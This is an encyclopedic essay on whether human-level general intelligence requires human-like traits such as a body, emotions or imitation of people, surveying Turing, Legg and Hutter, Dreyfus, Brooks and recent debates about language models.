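# Human-level and human-like intelligence: does general capability need a body, emotions or imitation of people?

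## What "human-level" and "human-like" mean

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), human-level intelligence means doing intellectual tasks as well as people do, or learning to do so, by any method. Human-like intelligence means resembling people in process, behaviour, motives or feeling, at any level of ability. The two are logically independent. A machine could in principle match people at every intellectual task without resembling them in any other way, and a creature could closely resemble people while being bad at nearly everything. Writers often treat the phrases as synonyms, however, and use both for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for a machine that is competent across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

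Defining "human-level" and "human-like" differently doesn't show that a machine can be one without the other. Having a heart and having kidneys are different properties, yet every healthy vertebrate has both. Someone who believes that a machine needs a body or emotions to be generally capable can accept both definitions and still hold that the properties are linked in a similar way. That is a claim about how minds work, which only evidence can establish or refute.

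### Level: attainment and learning

"As well as people" doesn't specify which people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans differ so much in ability, culture, education and access to tools that "the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point, and concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison, not a definition. The phrase is imprecise, and a careful claim has to specify the comparison group, such as typical adults or professionals in the field. But that is a poor reason to drop the term, since "world-class sprinter" is also a sociological comparison and race times still help us judge who is one.

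In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for human-level intelligence in tiers. Johnson, writing about the article for the University of California, describes a basic tier of literacy and adequate conversation, an expert tier that includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and a superhuman tier of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge that the leading language models (neural networks trained first to predict text) already meet the basic and expert tiers.

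Tiers of that kind mostly measure what a system can do now, rather than how quickly and reliably it learns new skills from limited experience. Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction since the 1940s. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised abilities, such as vocabulary, which draw on knowledge, and fluid abilities, such as solving a novel problem, which draw on it very little. As people age, their crystallised abilities tend to grow and their fluid abilities tend to decline.

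Some AI researchers think only the ability to learn should count as intelligence, and François Chollet built a measure of intelligence on that view. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns new skills under realistic resource limits, rather than which skills it already has. The paper also proposes abandoning human performance as the standard, arguing that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised capabilities. Researchers can accept the first proposal without the second, because they can still reasonably ask whether a system learns as fast as a person, which is a different question from whether it knows as much.

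### Likeness: process, behaviour, motives and feeling

"Human-like" has more separate meanings than "human-level". A system resembles people in process if it reaches its answers by similar steps, and in behaviour if an observer would find its conduct similar. It resembles them in motives if it pursues similar things for similar reasons. It resembles them in feeling only if it experiences something, as people do when they are in pain or pleased. An actor playing a widower behaves like one without sharing the grief, and a computer might likewise behave like a person without sharing the person's feelings.

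Researchers disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should specify how a system thinks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the need for human-like processes as an empirical question and recommends that definitions stay agnostic about it. This seems right, because requiring human-like thinking in the definition of human-level intelligence would assume an answer that should come from experiments.

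Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that researchers often conflate human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, including motives and feelings, and rarely ask how much of that psychology general intelligence needs. They note that even in advanced deep-learning systems, the motivation belongs to the user or trainer, not the machine. They also argue that a machine with a human-like psychology could suffer and would probably fear death, so building one just out of curiosity would be wrong. The ability to solve problems as well as a person would not by itself raise the same concern.

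### Five cases

The table compares five cases on the two parts of level and the four parts of likeness. The chatbot is something like ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered typed remarks largely by rearranging them. Some early users found its conversation quite human-like, as Hayes and Ford recalled in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995).

| Case | Human-level attainment | Human-level learning | Like people in process | Like people in behaviour | Like people in motives | Like people in feeling |
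|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Above it, at chess only | No | Barely | No | No | No sign of it |
| Simple chatbot that passes as a person | No | No | No | Yes, in short typed chats | No | No sign of it |
| Language model | Yes, on many intellectual tasks | Disputed | Disputed | Closely, in text | Disputed | Unknown |
| Human infant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its age | Yes | Yes |
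| Hypothetical learner with no human drives | Only in what it has learned so far | Yes, by stipulation | Open | Not necessarily | No, by stipulation | Open |

An infant is human-like in every sense but cannot yet do what an adult can. This example does not separate human-likeness from the ability to learn, because infants are the learners people compare machines to. A dog is a better example of that separation, since it shares hunger, fear and attachment with its owner and plainly thinks in some fashion, but will never learn algebra.

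Ability without likeness is harder to show. The chess engine has it, but only at one task, and the dispute is about general capability. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, pointed out that programs could beat anyone at chess, while engineers had yet to build an effective system that would fetch the set from a shelf and lay out the pieces. The hypothetical learner is general. It shows that human-level learning without human motives is a coherent idea, which is enough for logical independence, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build such a learner.

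Most of the argument is therefore about the language model, whose row has the most disputed entries and is the one where it is easiest to confuse one column with another. A model that writes "I would hate to let you down" has produced human-like behaviour. The sentence alone is not evidence of a motive, let alone a feeling, and lacking either would not make the model's mathematics wrong.

### How the terms became entangled

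Much of the confusion goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, though he was more careful than many of his readers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague, with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides appearance and voice, and Turing saw it as an advantage that the game drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. The machine therefore doesn't need a human body, but it succeeds by imitating a person, so the game tests for human-level ability through human-like behaviour.

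Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well anyway. On that reading, passing the test counts in a machine's favour, but failing it proves little. Later readers lost this asymmetry as they came to treat Turing's paper as an operational definition of intelligence. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* traces that change through the commentators' switch from Turing's name, the "imitation game", to "Turing test".

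Taken as a definition of intelligence, Turing's imitation game rewards disguise, because behaving like a person can conflict with showing ability. In Turing's example dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. Hayes and Ford describe a winning program in the Loebner competition, a staged version of the test, that sometimes deliberately mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges at the same competition mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative, well-made paragraphs.

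The standard reply to the demand that machine intelligence resemble human intelligence is that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Hayes and Ford compare hiding a machine's inhuman talents to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They argue that flight advanced once engineers gave up copying birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and pitch and yaw control as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launch catapults. By analogy, Hayes and Ford hold that intelligence rests on general principles that a machine can use without copying superficial human traits.

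Lateral stability in aeroplanes did come partly from watching birds. In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards tipped over by a gust seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and that the machine he was planning used the same principle. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, adds that people got the idea of flight without flapping from watching eagles soar. This doesn't refute Hayes and Ford, because Wright borrowed a principle without copying the feathers. But we can't learn from aeroplanes whether emotion, for example, is to intelligence what wing-twisting is to flight, or whether it is more like feathers.

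Zador and colleagues find a deeper fault in the comparison with flight. Aeronautical engineers never aimed for "bird-level" flight, whereas many AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have to study birds closely. Hayes and Ford themselves doubt that an aeroplane will ever land on a branch. An earlier article, *A critique of pure learning*, goes further and argues that what people want from an intelligent machine matches human capacities so closely that only a machine structured like a brain could provide it. That claim now looks too strong, at least for intellectual work, given how much language models can do while only loosely resembling brains. The milder point still holds that the more a list of tasks draws on everyday human life, such as cooking or handling quarrels, the more reaching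 human level may require human-like abilities.

The label "AGI" adds to the confusion because its meaning has changed. Christopher Kanan writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that in the 2000s it meant a machine with "human-like generality" that could learn new tasks and transfer knowledge, and that by the 2020s it meant a system that could do most economically valuable work. Kanan wants separate names for economic automation and human-like cognition. But the older meaning was mainly about learning ability, while Kanan's human-like target also includes embodiment and thinking by simulating outcomes internally, so it still mixes what a system can do with how closely it resembles a person.

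### How language models learn, and what they may lack

Developers first train a language model on an enormous collection of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of this text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, and then on feedback and tasks.

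That last stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the system according to a reward. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check that a proof holds or a program runs. The idea goes back at least to Turing, who described a "child machine" in which events leading up to a reward signal become more likely to recur and those leading up to a punishment signal become less likely. He remarked that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". He also noted that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so most teaching must use other, "unemotional" channels. In a language model, text prediction provides much of that other teaching.

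Rewards often arrive late, and a value function helps with the wait. It is a running estimate of how well things are going, available before anyone knows the outcome. Formally, the value of a situation *s* is the total reward the system expects from there on, with distant rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where γ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.9, makes a move, and lowers the estimate to 0.3 after the opponent replies. The drop of 0.6 shows that the move was probably a mistake, long before checkmate. Some people think emotions play a similar role in humans. The program's estimate, which is the output of its value function, is only a number, and a system can use it without feeling anything.

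Embodiment, which nothing so far involves, means having a body through which a system senses and acts. The body may be physical, like a robot's, or simulated, like that of a virtual animal in software that mimics physics. Zador and colleagues accept either kind in their proposed "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams as real beavers do. A model that receives photographs and cannot act on what it sees has a form of sensory input but no body. Turing expected the child machine to lack legs and possibly eyes, but this did not much concern him. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education needs only some form of two-way communication.

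Grounding is the connection between symbols or internal states and the things they are about. A person who knows no Hungarian and has only a Hungarian dictionary written in Hungarian could learn which words go together but never discover that *kutya* means dog. Researchers disagree about whether language models are in that position. Kanan lists lack of grounding among the reasons why language models will not become human-like AI, and thinks grounding requires some form of embodiment. The opposing argument is that text can provide grounding without a body, because people wrote it while in contact with the world and enough of the world's structure survives in what they wrote.

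### Three views and five questions

On one view, general capability does not require a body, emotions or likeness to people. Chen and colleagues take this view, arguing that although people are the standard example of general intelligence, many of the qualities associated with human thought are not essential to it.

A rival view holds that general capability needs a body. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that embodiment is the foundation of general intelligence because sensing and acting give a system its own goals and let it adapt flexibly to a changing world. Pothos and Widdows count embodiment among the ingredients of the highest human achievements and describe its absence as a current limitation of chatbots.

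A middle view is that a machine can match human learning ability without a body but cannot have human motives or empathy. On this view, those depend on innate drives that people evolved, such as hunger, pain and the wish for approval.

Five questions divide these views:

- Can a system understand the physical world without a body, from text, images or video alone?
- Does good decision-making depend on emotion, or will any sufficiently good value function do?
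- Does the ability of present machines come from imitating people, and if so, does imitation also bring human motives or limit how far the machines can go?
- Do machines learn as quickly as people, and generalise as well, meaning perform well in situations unlike those they met in training?
- Can a machine without a body or feelings empathise, either by working out what someone feels (cognitive empathy) or by feeling something in response (affective empathy)?

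## The case that general intelligence needs no body, emotions or likeness to people

This view defines intelligence by what a system achieves and leaves open how the system does it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what these had in common, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition as an equation.

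### A measure of intelligence without a body in it

For Legg and Hutter, an agent is anything that exchanges signals with an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent might be a robot, a program or a person pressing buttons, and the environment might be a maze or a card game. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total. The score of an agent π is then

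Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter defend these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. An intelligent agent should usually choose the simpler pattern, and the weights favour agents that do.

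Three ten-round games, the last two adapted from Legg and Hutter, show how the sum works. In each round the player presses A or B.

- **Constant:** pressing A pays 0.1.
- **Alternating:** a press pays 0.1 if it differs from the one before.
- **Slide:** pressing A means resting at the bottom of a playground slide, which pays 0.01. Pressing B means climbing, which pays nothing, but in the next round the player slides down and collects 0.2 whatever they press.

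Nobody can compute K exactly, so suppose the shortest programs for these games take 3, 4 and 6 bits. One agent always presses A. The other agent, a learner, knows it is playing one of the three games but not which. It presses A first, works out the game from the reward (0.1, 0 or 0.01), and plays as well as possible from then on.

| Game | Weight | Always A: reward | Always A: weighted | Learner: reward | Learner: weighted |
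|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/8 | 1.00 | 0.1250 | 1.00 | 0.1250 |
| Alternating | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.0563 |
| Slide | 1/64 | 0.10 | 0.0016 | 0.82 | 0.0128 |
| Total | | | 0.1266 | | 0.1941 |

The learner scores about 50% higher because it adapts. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue cannot adapt, so Legg and Hutter expect it to score very low. It is useless outside chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment.

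The formula does not mention limbs, neurons, feelings or people. When critics ask about emotion or consciousness, Legg and Hutter answer that these matter only if they affect performance, in which case the score already reflects them. They also wonder whether people would outscore some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. The score therefore measures general capability, and a system could score high without having human-level intelligence or have human-level intelligence without scoring high.

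The weights are the weak point because K depends on the programming language, and a different language can reverse a ranking. Suppose a fourth game gives no reward in the first round and 0.1 for every later A, but no further reward once the player presses B. The learner receives nothing in the first round, mistakes the game for the alternating one, presses B and ends with zero. The agent that always presses A collects 0.9. In a language that described this game in a single bit, the game's weight would be 1/2 and that agent would outscore the learner by 0.58 to 0.19.

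Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a general version of this trap against AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the highest possible score. Depending on the choice of language, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable strategy can score close to the maximum. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet the ones that need fewer determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. So nobody can use the formula to rank a language model against a person, but it does show that one can define general capability precisely without mentioning a body.

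However, a property can be necessary even if it is missing from a definition. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define an agent only by its success at goals with several steps, and prove that the choices of any agent that succeeds widely enough contain a predictive model of its environment. The proof uses goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to work, and from enough such choices an algorithm can estimate the probability of each result of each action. If an action has a given result half the time, and the agent does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. With goals of up to 5,001 steps, it is off by at most 0.01.

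The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned, so it applies to both robots and disembodied software. This only mildly favours the view that a body is unnecessary, because the theorem shows that a capable agent needs a model of its world but not whether an agent without a body could acquire a good enough one.

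### Judging machines as we judge people

Chen and colleagues think that language models already prove the case by example. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with depth in several domains. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. When a stranger converses sensibly, solves hard problems and gives good practical advice, we conclude that the stranger is intelligent because that best explains the performance, and we don't need to examine the stranger's brain. Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines the same way. They add that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a human-like architecture, and that no person has the first two.

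Some of the evidence for their basic and expert tiers is more relevant than the rest. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. This experiment measures how human a model seems in typed chat. Olympiad medals and expert problem-solving are better evidence of capability, because a machine cannot get a proof right by seeming human.

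Several critics reply that behaviour cannot settle whether language models have general intelligence. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci argues that this mechanism fully explains what the models do, so there is no need to assume understanding or intelligence. On this view, artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not explain.

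But "token prediction" describes the task developers trained the model on, not the computations that training produced, just as natural selection explains why eyes exist but not how a retina works. Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Explaining how a system works also wouldn't show that it isn't intelligent. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists traced every human thought to the firing of neurons.

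Knowing how language models work has also been a poor guide to what they can do. AI systems produced several original proofs before the end of 2026, although one contributor to the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* had argued that there was no reason to expect such proofs from language models, which work by correlation and so can fill gaps between known examples but not go beyond them.

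Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks just means tasks that require intelligence, and that it is too broad to separate intelligence from mimicry. He grants that intelligence need not look the way it does in people, but wants a criterion for when something is too unlike the human case to count. His own criterion is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one to another. He denies that computers have this ability, because they process symbols by their physical form and not by their meaning. He compares them to stage magicians. In his view, we know what sort of methods magicians use, so however good a trick is, we know that it isn't magic without having to weigh up explanations.

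Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks they mean. The comparison with magic is weaker than it looks as an argument about capability, because a magician only appears to saw an assistant in half, while a program that proves a theorem produces a real proof. Feser may still be right that the program grasps no meaning, but that is a claim about understanding or likeness in process. Legg and Hutter would answer that understanding matters to them only where it changes performance.

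The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A look-up table with a stored reply to every possible input could pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Covering every 1,000-character message from an alphabet of 30 would take about 10^1477 entries, while the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin replies that the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to be conceivable. That seems right as an objection to defining intelligence as behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because no real machine could store enough answers to handle unfamiliar problems by looking them up.

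Maudlin also argues that background knowledge properly affects what we infer. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a shop known to stock convincing imitations. We know that a person who answers well has a human brain and schooling, and that a language model has neither, so it is not prejudice to require more evidence from the machine. This weakens the claim by Chen and colleagues that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence. Less evidence is enough for people because we already know a good deal about which human abilities go together. Researchers have to test a machine's abilities directly and over a wide range.

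There are also doubts about whether the evidence shows human-level learning ability or human-level attainment. Some object that language models need far more examples than a child. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is a good answer about attainment, but they in effect concede the point about learning ability, since the second player learned faster. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, doubts the attainment too. He observes at Leiter Reports that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because judges often leave their real reasons out of their written opinions. Another contributor answered that this was ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Even if so, a model that never receives the missing information may still fall short of a good judge.

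### Strange intelligence

Researchers who test machines widely also need to know how to interpret the failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours in how it acts or how it works. By this measure, an octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either because it did not evolve and does not need to find food or a mate. They expect a strange intelligence to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within one domain. A contributor to Leiter Reports gave an example from early 2026, when language models asked for a labelled picture of a possum would draw the animal well but label its foot "ear".

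Critics often treat mistakes that people would not make as evidence that an AI system is not really intelligent. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image classifier that had labelled it correctly will then label it as something absurd. On the usual interpretation, the classifier never learned the concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the interpretation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that classifiers respond consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. On this view, the classifier does have a method for recognising images, but the method is so unlike the human one that it produces different errors. Optical illusions fool people too, and a creature immune to them would be wrong to conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

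This defence depends on treating intelligence as many abilities with no correct way of weighting them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore reject any single scale, including Legg and Hutter's total, and Leike and Hutter's proof that this total depends on an arbitrary choice supports their position. The blog post *Turing cycles* similarly answers Chen and colleagues' question with yes in one sense and no in another, because human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities. The same reasoning also limits what enthusiasts can claim, because a high IQ test score is no better a guide to a machine's general ability than one ridiculous mistake.

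Chilson and Schwitzgebel define generality as success over a broad range of goals and environments, so "strangeness" can excuse isolated failures, but widespread failure would count against generality. Their comparison with illusions leaves out people's ability to correct for them. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them with a ruler and allow for the illusion afterwards. Testing whether a machine can catch its own odd errors when it has the means to check is probably more revealing than testing whether it makes them.

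### Can a mind do without a body?

Chen and colleagues regard the demand for a body as a human-centred bias, and say that people make this demand only of AI. They argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

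But Hawking learned with a working body. Doctors diagnosed his motor neurone disease when he was 21, long after he had learned to walk, handle objects and talk, and he could still see and hear afterwards. We naturally imagine that the alien evolved with some kind of body and that the brain came from a skull. These examples show that an adult mind can survive the loss of movement, but not that a mind can develop without ever having had a body. Only the language model has never had one, and it learned from text written by people who did.

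Two commenters at Daily Nous also criticize the argument's wording. Will Conner points out that defenders of embodiment care whether a system can receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not whether it has a human body. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then dismiss physical tasks as a human-centred requirement. The radio alien fails that definition if controlling a body is a cognitive task, and if it isn't one, the definition has excluded bodies before the argument begins. Restricting the claim to intellectual tasks removes the inconsistency but leaves open whether a system must learn some of those tasks through a body.

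Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, offer a more careful argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation requires a way to rank situations as better or worse. The system's symbols must be grounded in something outside them, but that something can be digital.
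3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text from its statistics.
4. Understanding causes requires acting and observing what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. A digital environment can have such rules.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve them. Reinforcement learning provides both, and has produced superhuman players of chess and Go.
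6. So intelligence requires grounding at most, and no body.

Ma and Narayanan support the first premise by arguing that anything with the four properties would satisfy five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's. They leave emotion and consciousness off the list because they consider these human properties, and they accept that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals. A contributor to Leiter Reports disagrees, arguing that a system with borrowed goals has only borrowed intelligence, like a calculator. But the source of an agent's goals affects its independence more than its capability. A surgeon whose hospital chooses the patients needs no less skill than one who chooses them.

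A Go program learns from experience and a language model predicts text, but showing that different machines without bodies can each have one of the four properties doesn't show that a single machine can have all four at a human level. Ma and Narayanan try to fill this gap with a thought experiment about a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and sets out to earn money, while a cooperative person passes the checks against bots and transfers the funds. They argue that such an agent, "if implemented optimally", could match its human partner at arbitrarily complex tasks, but this is roughly the claim their opponents dispute.

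Ma and Narayanan's conclusion also depends partly on how they define embodiment, which is as spatial presence in the physical world. An agent with a simulated body in a simulated world could therefore count as a digital agent, though many people who think a body is necessary would accept a simulated one. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects to the idea of disembodied software because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. Ma and Narayanan reply to this kind of objection that different computers can carry out the same computation. Even if intelligence does depend on hardware, it doesn't follow that it needs senses and limbs.

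The most important limit on Ma and Narayanan's conclusion is their own expectation that artificial intelligence will arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. For intellectual work, the opposite has happened so far, and the most capable general systems are language models without bodies. Ma and Narayanan also say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, and that a machine could in theory acquire it from images and sound, but they concede that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to get it. For physical tasks such as cooking dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen, they therefore concede most of what defenders of embodiment claim.

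## The case that general intelligence needs a body

People who hold that intelligence needs a body may mean any of three things. The constitutive claim is that bodily activity is part of thinking. The developmental claim is that a system needs a body to become intelligent, even if it could later manage without one, as Hawking largely did. The practical claim is only that building intelligence without a body takes more effort or time. In the same way, moving the strings is part of playing the violin, practice is necessary to become good at it, and a teacher makes learning easier but isn't essential.

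Different evidence counts against each claim. A machine that could do every intellectual task people can do, without ever having had a body, would refute the developmental claim. It would not refute the constitutive claim, because a defender could answer that the machine gets the right results without thinking. But that answer is about whether the machine's process resembles human thought, and it doesn't make the machine any less capable. The practical claim fails if building a capable machine without a body takes fewer resources, as it has so far for intellectual work.

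### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligent behaviour rests on bodily skill. He disputed many researchers' assumption that people unconsciously manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, as most AI programs of the time did. His argument drew on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it, and especially on Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

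Dreyfus starts from the observation that people recognise things through a vague sense of the whole, which determines how the details seem, and not by checking off features. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who takes the apple for wax, and like moisture to someone who thinks it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water and gets milk by mistake tastes neither until they form the right expectation. The programs Dreyfus criticised had to start with definite details and build up to the whole.

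Dreyfus then argues that these expectations belong to the body. A learner driver begins by consciously following rules, and at some point the body takes over. Dreyfus thinks the new skill is more flexible than the rules were, so the driver is not simply following them without noticing. Bodily skill also transfers, so a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or eye. They judge when they have recognised it by whether they are coping, rather than by checking a list of features, and what counts as coping depends on what they are trying to do. People can scratch an ear or the middle of their back without working out any geometry, while researchers at MIT had to program a mechanical arm to calculate its way to a block.

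Dreyfus concluded that artificial intelligence requires an artificial agent with a body. Putting a digital computer in a robot would not be enough, he argued, because the computer could not control the body in the way human skill requires. He allowed that an agent made of parts sufficiently like ours might succeed.

Part of this has turned out to be wrong. Dreyfus used speech recognition as one of his main examples, writing that "no one knows how to begin" to make a versatile dictation machine and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now take dictation, using digital hardware and no body. Dreyfus had inferred that only a body could do this because people don't do it by explicit rules, but neural networks turned out to be another possibility. They learn patterns from examples without anyone writing the rules, and in a language model the surrounding text changes how the network represents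 each word, much as the wax changes the look of the film on the apple.

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that neural networks might show that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a theory of the world, but they raised a new difficulty. A network has to treat new cases like the right old ones, and the examples don't determine which cases are alike. A number series on an intelligence test, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, can be continued in more than one way, and people agree on the answer because they share a sense of what is reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that to acquire that sense from its own experience, and not from a trainer, a network must share "our needs, desires, and emotions" and have a humanlike body that can be injured.

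This argument is about human likeness, specifically what a network would need to arrive at human judgements by itself. Language models instead got much of their sense of what is reasonable from human text and trainers' feedback. They may not have learned it the way people do, but that doesn't make their judgements useless. The argument also doesn't rule out a machine that generalises well in ways people would find odd.

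Dreyfus's point about relevance has lasted better. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus recalls that Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts. Dreyfus thought the harder problem was knowing which facts mattered at a given moment. Minsky suggested storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each with its own list of relevant facts. But the program would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, and so on without end. Dreyfus says people avoid this regress because learning changes how a situation looks to them. Someone who knows a city well sees which way to go without searching through stored facts about its streets.

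This is a good argument against stored descriptions, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body. Training also changes how a neural network responds to a situation, so the network doesn't have to search a list of facts for the relevant ones. A body might still be necessary for learning what matters in a kitchen or a crowded street, but that is a narrower claim than Dreyfus's.

### Building from the bottom up

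In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that engineers should build intelligence in roughly the order it evolved. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Brooks inferred that perceiving and moving are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do both. So he set out to build simple, complete robots that worked in ordinary rooms, and to add abilities one layer at a time.

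An early example was Allen, a wheeled robot with a ring of sonar sensors. Three layers of control ran at the same time:

1. The bottom layer keeps Allen from hitting things. It treats each sonar echo as a push away from an object, stronger when the object is closer, adds up the pushes and turns Allen in the resulting direction. If something is directly ahead, it stops the robot.
2. The middle layer makes Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random direction and treats this as a pull. It adds the pull to the pushes from nearby objects, and the combined direction replaces the one from the bottom layer.
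3. The top layer makes Allen explore. It looks for a distant open space, suspends the wandering and supplies a heading towards that space. This heading also goes into the sum of pushes and pulls, so Allen still swerves around obstacles. Meanwhile the layer tracks how far Allen has strayed and corrects the heading.

If someone steps in front of Allen as it crosses a room, the echoes from their legs make it veer to one side. It goes around them, and the top layer steers it back on course. Allen has no concept of a person and no lasting map of the room that the person's arrival could make outdated. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something.

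Dreyfus called this an important advance but thought it avoided the problem of relevance. Allen's successors responded to a few fixed features that their designers had chosen, and they didn't learn, so he compared them to ants. Brooks then joined a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and handle objects. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also worked on Cog, told him that they had made progress on all the goals, but slowly, for lack of graduate students. Dreyfus was unconvinced, and his brother had once compared such optimism to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon.

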